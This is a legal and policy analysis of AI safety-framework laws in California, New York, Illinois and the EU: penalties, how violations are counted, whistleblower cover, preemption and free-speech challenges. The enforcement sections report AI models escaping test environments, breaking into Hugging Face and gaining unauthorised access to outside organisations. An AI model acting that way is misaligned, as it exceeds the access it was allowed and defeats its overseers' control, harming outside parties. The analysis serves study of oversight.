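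| Illinois from 2028 | Yes | Only if she counts as an employee |
| EU | Perhaps, if its other tests do not satisfy Article 55 | Yes, if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Proposed federal amendment | No federal plan duty exists | Yes, if she reasonably believed that the omission created a substantial and specific danger |
| Article 22 (repealed), for a skipped step in a climate plan | Perhaps, because the duty was one of effort | Yes, on the same terms as in the EU row above |

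California's result is the hardest to defend, because a contractor with evidence of a clear violation lacks the protection an employee with the same evidence would have. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to report the violation before knowing whether the court would agree. Illinois legislators had a solution available in an earlier General Assembly bill, which counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks as employees.

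Her protection would be different if she worked for an outside evaluation company. New York's law mainly concerns what a person's own employer does, so it might not cover a report about her employer's client. The EU directive covers the staff of contractors and also forbids retaliation against a business connected with the whistleblower, such as cancelling its contract. California gives evaluation companies no protection, although SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use such companies.

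These protections also depend on where a whistleblower works, because the EU directive operates through member states' national laws. A contractor in San Francisco could send her evidence to the AI Office, but she would struggle to use European law against an American company that dismissed her in California. Her safest course might be to show the evidence to an employee, who could then report the breach under section 1102.5.

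## Who can punish a breach, and has anyone done so?

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can sue a large frontier developer that does not follow its framework, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches the AI Act. By early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. California has sued OpenAI, but under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and may soon open formal investigations.

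### Penalties in the three states

Under SB 53, the California Legislature made a large frontier developer liable to a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish, or to send to the state, a document that meets the act's requirements;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

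Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The act lists no factors for judging severity, so a court would have to decide, for example, whether a skipped safety test is less serious if the model later turns out to be harmless.

The New York State Senate copied the four grounds but capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same caps, according to Latham & Watkins, and also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General. Neither state's framework duty has taken effect, so for now California is the only state that can punish a company for breaking its framework.

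Neither New York nor Illinois gives private people a right to sue under its act. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and might use the developer's breach of its framework as evidence of carelessness. California's position is less clear, because SB 53 reserves its penalties for the Attorney General but preserves rights under other laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money through an illegal business practice sue to stop it and recover what they paid. A business that bought access to a model because of a promise in the developer's framework might sue under that law, but it would have to show that the broken promise caused its loss.

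The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties. Suppose a start-up with $400 million in revenue trains a frontier model and conceals a critical safety incident. It has broken SB 53, which requires every frontier developer to report such incidents, but faces no penalty under the act. The Attorney General could perhaps bring a case under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

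In New York, the office in the Department of Financial Services can also impose a small penalty without the Attorney General going to court. If a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement, the office can, after a hearing, charge it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

SB 53's penalty clause authorizes only monetary penalties, so a judge cannot use it to order a developer to run a test it skipped, restore a safeguard or withdraw a model. California's Attorney General has to use another law to get such an order.

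### The Commission's powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code.

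The Commission can also request that a provider take measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although these are "requests" under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently breached the Act, refused access to a model, or gave incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

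When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The requirement to consider commitments is the legal basis for expecting signatories to the Code to receive lower fines. A commitment could also count against a signatory, because a company that promised in writing to take a precaution will find it hard to argue that it did not know the precaution was necessary.

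The Commission cannot yet fine a company for failing to assess the risks of models released before 2 August 2025, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The leading developers replace their most capable models often, so this delay matters less each month.

### A $1 million penalty and a 3% fine

The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day. It treats revenue as equal to turnover and includes the fines that would have applied to breaches of Article 22, the repealed climate provision.

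| Penalty | Maximum | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |
| Article 22, at the lowest maximum that the 2024 directive allowed | $2.5 billion | 5% | About 18 days |

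To match the maximum European fine, California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 violations and persuade a court to impose the maximum penalty for each.

Suppose a promised safety test would delay a release by two weeks, and the new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day. The company would gain $140 million by skipping the test. A single $1 million penalty would take back less than 1% of that, even if the company were certain to be caught. With a $1.5 billion fine, skipping the test would stop being profitable once the chance of being fined rose above about 9%.

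That comparison is a little unfair to California, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of yearly revenue, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of Meta's. A lawsuit also has costs beyond the penalty. The state could make a company's emails public in court, and a finding that the company had lied about safety might drive away customers. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they depend on how much customers care about such a finding.

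A fixed cap also weighs most heavily on the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.17% of revenue, more than 80 times the share for the $50 billion company. The European rule has a similar effect only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because the €15 million figure replaces the percentage for them. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could in theory owe 15% of it.

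### What counts as one violation

The state caps apply to each violation, but none of the penalty clauses quoted above specifies how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any model, it will test the model's ability to help make biological weapons. It then releases three models without the test and falsely states in each model's transparency report that it followed its framework. By the time the Attorney General sues, each model has been on the market for 100 days.

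| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model released without the test | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each untested model and each false report | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each day that each untested model was on the market | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

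The third method fits the text best because the framework required a separate test each time, and the act lists false statements and failures to follow the framework as separate grounds. The developer could argue that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" describes a single violation, however many promises it broke. But under that reading, a company that had already skipped one test could skip the next without a further penalty.

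Daily counting is harder to defend, because New York's legislators wrote "for each day" into the penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not into the main penalty clause, which suggests they did not intend it there. Nolan reported that penalties under SB 53 could depend on how long a company's noncompliance lasted as well as how severe it was. The act mentions only severity, though a court could reasonably treat a long breach as more severe and impose a larger penalty, up to the $1 million limit.

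The word "subsequent" in New York's law is also ambiguous. The table's $16 million total depends on the $3 million cap applying from the second violation in the same lawsuit. A developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already punished an earlier one. That reading would reduce the total to $6 million. Legislators could settle these questions with a sentence or two, and New York's new office might try to do so by regulation.

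Even if violations are counted generously, the total penalty is small for the largest developers. Once all three framework duties are in force, the same six violations could bring penalties of $6 million in California and $16 million each in New York and Illinois. The company earning $50 billion a year would earn the combined $38 million in less than seven hours.

### Could authorities have punished a failure to carry out a climate plan?

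The EU's 2024 due diligence directive made national authorities responsible for enforcing climate transition plans. Article 22 required a company to "adopt and put into effect" its plan, but Article 25 required the authorities to supervise only the plan's "adoption and design". An authority clearly had to check whether a steelmaker, for example, had a plan with proper targets, but it was less clear whether the authority could act if the steelmaker then ignored the plan.

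The text gives some support to a narrow reading. Article 25 expressly empowered authorities to demand information and investigate compliance with Articles 7 to 16, which deal with human rights and environmental harm in a company's operations and supply chains. Article 22, which covers climate transition plans, is outside that range, so a company could have argued that legislators deliberately gave authorities no power to investigate whether it was carrying out its plan.

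The broader reading seems better. Article 25 also let authorities order a company to end any infringement of the national laws implementing the directive, and Article 27 required penalties for such infringements. Those laws would have had to include the duty to put the plan into effect. If authorities could never punish a breach of that duty, it would have had little purpose. An authority might still have struggled to prove a breach, because the duty only required a company to make an effort. A steelmaker that postponed a new furnace when steel prices collapsed, for example, could have claimed that it had tried to follow its plan.

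American legislators avoided this uncertainty by expressly making failure to follow the framework punishable. The climate directive was stricter in other ways. It would have let authorities order a company to correct a defective plan, and it required each country to set its maximum fine at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover. The 2026 reform that repealed Article 22 also replaced that minimum with a 3% cap for the directive's remaining duties, the same percentage as in the AI Act.

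Neither approach would have helped private individuals much. The directive's original compensation rules covered failures to prevent or end harm to people and the environment in a company's operations and supply chains, but not failures to carry out a climate plan.

### Banks and the power to demand a stronger plan

The repeal of Article 22 left another European plan duty in place. Under Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, as amended in 2024, a bank's management must prepare plans for the financial risks the bank faces from environmental, social and governance factors. EU countries had to apply the rule from January 2026. The plans must contain measurable targets and cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, including risks from the move to a climate-neutral economy. For example, a bank that lends heavily to coal companies must plan for the possibility that they cannot repay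 their loans.

The duty protects the bank and its depositors rather than the climate. A bank can keep lending to a polluting company if it manages the financial risk well, so the rule is less ambitious than Article 22 was. But supervisors have more control over the plan. They review it regularly, and under Article 104 of the directive they can require a bank to reduce these risks by changing its strategy, governance or risk management. This can include asking for stronger targets, measures and actions in the plan.

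This power lets a supervisor act when it thinks a bank's targets are too low, even if the bank is meeting them and has lost no money. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can also charge a bank for each day it fails to comply with a decision. In November 2025 it charged the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for missing a deadline to assess how far climate and environmental risks affected its business. That case concerned an earlier demand rather than an Article 76 plan, but it shows that a supervisor can punish a bank for poor planning before the risk causes any loss.

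No American AI law lets a regulator act on a framework itself, as a bank supervisor can with a bank's transition plan. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to request measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, which applies to a particular model after an evaluation.

Copying the bank rule would be difficult for now. Bank supervisors have decades of data on failed loans and large teams that visit banks and read internal documents. A California official who told a developer to lower its threshold for biological weapons would have much less evidence to justify the new level.

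### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", which meant it treated the model as able to contribute to significant cyber harm, especially if people automated its use.

The group argued that, given this rating, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage. According to Nolan, the group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

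OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. The company said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

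The Midas Project replied that it doubted OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy in the new model, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before releasing the new model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

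Johnston points out that OpenAI would probably have complied with SB 53 if, the day before the release, it had adopted a new version of the framework that limited the safeguards to models with long-range autonomy. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change and justify it. OpenAI instead said its statement clarified what the framework had always meant, so its defence depends on the original wording.

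To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was then OpenAI's framework under SB 53, that the promise applied to any model with a high cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI had not kept it. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no definitive way of measuring. Winning would probably bring a penalty of at most $1 million. A second penalty, for claiming to have complied, would be harder to obtain because SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

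The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding or penalty over the release has become public. The accusation, which has been denied, therefore remains unresolved, and other developers still do not know how a court would interpret an unclear promise.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

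California took much firmer action after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident. His office then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and continued to monitor the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

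On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it had strict controls, then using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

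One allegation is close to a breach of a plan duty. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state uses this to argue that the company's public statements about safety were misleading. Internal policies are not necessarily part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, so the state could prove this allegation without proving a breach of the framework.

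OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The first argument is a weak legal defence, since a company can break the law even if its competitors do too.

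The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger and give up any profits the practices produced, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but California courts can find a great many violations of the Unfair Competition Law in one campaign of misleading statements.

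In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of communications and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each of them, the maximum penalty would be $250 million per defendant. The same method under SB 53 would produce a maximum of $100 billion. Courts are unlikely to accept that, so they will probably count violations of SB 53 more narrowly.

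The case also shows how hard it is to get information from a developer. According to Xinhua's report of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. California can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, whereas the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for an incomplete answer to a formal request, which gives the company a much stronger reason to answer fully the first time.

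### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers about two months after it received them. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

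Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

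On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine.

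A case would test how far the AI Act applies to a company's internal research. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exempts both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything a company does before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that "development" refers to how that model was developed. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show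 that the tested model was already on sale in Europe.

The timing of the attack could also limit a fine. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the July attack. The Commission could avoid this by focusing on failures that continued into August, or on inadequate answers to its October requests.

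The Commission may also settle for changes in the companies' conduct. Under the AI Act, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting any measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. A company might, for example, promise to keep its most capable models off the internet during hacking tests and let outside experts inspect the test environment. The Commission could then fine the company if it broke that promise.

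## Can the duties be struck down or repealed?

Congress could override the state laws, or a court could hold that some of the required disclosures violate companies' right to free speech. The legislatures that created the duties could also withdraw them, as the EU did with Article 22. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026, and California officials were trying to make the state's rules stricter.

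### What the president can do without Congress

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considers burdensome. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot cancel a state statute. To do that, a president needs an act of Congress, a regulation an agency makes under powers given by Congress, or a court ruling.

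Trump therefore acted indirectly. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

None of these is a sure way to eliminate SB 53. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, but SB 53 applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers must house pigs, although most of the pork sold in the state came from outside it. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications networks, and would have to persuade a court that Congress had also given it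 power over AI developers' safety practices. A state that loses broadband money can still keep its AI law.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could override the state laws directly, but it has been reluctant to do so without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main proposals of 2026 paired an override of state laws with federal safety rules.

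On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft bill that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

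A state's framework duty would probably count as a law targeting development. If the three years began on 1 March 2027, California and New York would have to stop enforcing their framework duties until March 2030, and Illinois's duty, due to start in January 2028, would begin more than two years late. Developers would still have to deal with catastrophic risk, but they would answer to the federal government.

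In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, similar to the standard that New York's legislators removed from the RAISE Act. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but they could no longer decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

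These drafts faced competition from dozens of bills that members of both chambers had introduced to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They take control in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A bill that only cancelled state laws would probably fail in Congress, and Trump might not sign one that only added duties. The most likely compromise is a federal safety law that replaces the state ones. That law could weaken or strengthen the plan duty, depending largely on whether it required developers to follow their plans as well as disclose them.

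### How SB 53 gives way to federal law

The California Legislature provided that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without that provision. More unusually, it provided that a developer's contract with a federal body prevails where the contract "strictly conflicts" with the act. For example, if the Defense Department bought a special version of a model and its contract forbade the developer to publish anything about that version, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on it. Federal agencies can therefore create exceptions through individual contracts, without an act of Congress.

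SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not impose a stricter framework duty on the companies based there.

A federal standard can also replace California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with California's incident rules as long as it meets that standard, even if the standard does not require it to report anything to California. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53, so a developer could make voluntary federal guidance legally binding on itself by declaring that it will follow it.

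This option does not extend to frameworks. A developer that follows the federal standard is "deemed in compliance with this section", meaning section 22757.13, which covers incidents. The framework duty is in section 22757.12, so a developer that met a federal standard for frameworks would still have to publish and follow a framework under California law. It could use one document for both purposes, but California's Attorney General could still enforce the state duty.

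### The free speech challenge to climate disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and it also protects companies. Courts readily accept some compelled speech, such as ingredient lists on food labels, but they are much more suspicious when a state makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject.

Much depends on whether a court considers the required statement commercial speech. If it does, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves that interest without going much further than necessary. Otherwise, the court generally applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and the state usually loses.

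The closest precedent for SB 53 is the lawsuit over two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups sued to block both laws (Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

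A district judge refused to block either law in August 2025. On 18 November, six weeks before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 while it considered the case. Morrison Foerster (2025) pointed out that the brief order did not make clear whether the judges expected the free speech argument to succeed. The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the plaintiffs, said that companies would otherwise have had to "engage in speech that can't be undone" (CalChamber, *Ninth Circuit Court Pauses Enforcement of Senate Bill 261*, 2025). The challengers then withdrew an emergency application to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

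On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit gave a fuller answer:

| Requirement | What a company must disclose | The court's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys | Commercial speech, probably constitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and other sources it does not control | Noncommercial speech, probably unconstitutional |
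| SB 261 | Its climate-related financial risks | Noncommercial speech, probably unconstitutional |

For Scopes 1 and 2, the majority emphasised that companies were reporting facts about their own operations that mattered to investors. It compared the figures to product warnings and noted that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy (WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026)). It also credited studies in which such compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

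SB 261 failed because it required companies to disclose more than facts. A company would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence its strategy. The court considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court added that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

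The ruling is not final, because the court considered only which side was likely to win. The losing parties had until about 23 November to ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court could also take it. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without Scope 3, and WilmerHale warns that the whole law could be struck down. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling.

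### Is a framework more like an emissions figure or a risk report?

Parts of a framework resemble the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit considered unconstitutional. Under SB 53, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and must summarise its assessments of that risk in its transparency reports. Both involve predictions about disasters that have never happened, and people disagree strongly about how likely those disasters are. A developer that considers such fears exaggerated could argue that California is forcing it to speak as if they were reasonable.

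Other parts are closer to Scope 1 and 2 figures. A developer states facts about its own conduct when it describes who may access its model weights or whether outside experts tested a model. A release date or a list of supported languages is even less controversial. The developer can also write that it thinks the risks are small, because SB 53 requires it to describe its approach, not to endorse the Legislature's view.

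The duties to implement and comply with a framework are easier to defend. If a state can require a chemical plant to inspect its tanks, it can presumably require an AI developer to run the tests it promised. These duties regulate what the developer does, although they depend on a document it has to write.

California would face two difficulties in defending compulsory publication. First, it could not easily show that publishing frameworks reduces catastrophic risk, because there are no studies comparable to those on emissions, and the Future of Life Institute's safety scores for leading companies hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Second, the companies could argue that voluntary publication was working, because most of them had published safety policies before SB 53. The state's best reply is the Legislature's finding that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough.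 The state could also argue that frameworks are commercial speech, because customers use them to decide whether a product is safe, but a general policy on a company's website is further removed from a sale than a warning on a box.

Developers would have a weaker case against the duty to send confidential reports to the state, because it does not require them to tell the public anything. The ban on false statements would probably survive a challenge from a company that deceived its customers, but it may be vulnerable if applied to an executive's false claim in, say, an essay on AI policy. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals because the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies.

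The Ninth Circuit's decision concerned only the climate laws. The best-known AI developers have so far publicly complied with SB 53, with Anthropic and OpenAI both publishing frameworks for it. But AI companies are willing to make free speech arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. Trump's executive order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

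If a court blocked the publication duty in SB 53, the rest of the act would probably survive, because the California Legislature stated that the act's provisions are severable. Developers would still have to write and follow a framework, but the act does not require them to send it to the state. The Attorney General might therefore need a subpoena to find out what a company had promised. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York and Illinois, which could reach a different conclusion about nearly identical duties.

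Developers that win such a case could end up with less freedom than they have now. A state that cannot make a developer publish its opinion of a risk can still try to regulate the risk itself, as the Ninth Circuit suggested for emissions. California's legislators could respond by requiring particular tests or security measures.

### How the EU removed Article 22

The EU repealed the climate plan duty 20 months after creating it; no court struck it down. The repeal was part of Omnibus I, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's sustainability laws. In February 2025, the Commission proposed keeping the transition plan but dropping the duty to put it into effect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted on 24 February 2026 and published two days later, removed both: "Article 22 is deleted".

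Legislators said they removed the duty to adopt transition plans because the rules were disproportionate, "particularly due to the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities", and could create legal uncertainty. The package as a whole was meant to reduce reporting burdens and make European companies more competitive. Legislators did not argue that transition plans had failed to reduce emissions, and they could not have known, since no company had yet had to adopt one under Article 22. The European Union kept the rest of the due diligence directive in a weaker form, which will apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

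Opponents of AI rules use some of the same arguments. The most prominent is competitiveness, and Trump justified his executive order largely by the need to win a global AI race. Another is legal uncertainty, which Hochul raised in her objections to the first RAISE Act and Meta gave as a reason for refusing to sign the EU Code.

Cost is a weaker argument against the AI laws than against Article 22, because most of the developers under the state laws already had safety policies, while many of the companies under Article 22 had never written a transition plan. The burden on officials is also light in California, where nobody in government has to approve or even receive a framework. That burden could become a more serious objection in the EU, where the AI Office has to read long reports on each model.

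Overlapping laws raise different issues in the climate and AI debates. Large European companies already had to disclose any transition plan under the reporting directive, so legislators could delete Article 22 without ending all disclosure. In the United States, critics complain about a patchwork of state laws. That is a good reason to replace the state laws with one federal rule, but not to remove them without a replacement. The complaint is also not very persuasive for frameworks so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text.

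The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 55 unchanged, which suggests that legislators see AI safety and climate transition plans differently, possibly because AI companies' own disclosures have made the danger from AI seem more immediate. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month, but too late to have had much influence on the amendments.

Article 22 was repealed before any company had built its compliance around it and before its supporters could show results, which suggests that a plan duty is easiest to repeal at that stage. Illinois's framework and audit duties will be at that stage until January 2028. California's duty has some protection because developers have already written their frameworks and the state has begun to rely on public safety commitments. Repealing it would save those developers little money.

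### Proposals to strengthen the duties

In California, the pressure is now mostly to strengthen the duties rather than repeal them. In December 2026, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator announced a bill to strengthen the state's guardrails on AI and impose "speed limits" on its development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). A speed limit would be a large change from SB 53, which lets each developer decide how fast it moves. It would be easier than a disclosure rule to defend against a free speech challenge, but it would give companies more reason to ask Congress to preempt state law. The bill still has to pass both houses of the Legislature, and the decision to sign it would fall to Newsom's successor, because his term ends in January 2027.

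Some developers also support state regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the final vote. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026 it asked California for stricter rules. Its models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, so it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible.

Support from AI developers makes it less likely that California will repeal SB 53 at the industry's request. It is weaker evidence that the law is demanding, because a company that already publishes a framework gains something when its competitors have to publish one too, and gives up very little as long as it can choose what the framework promises.
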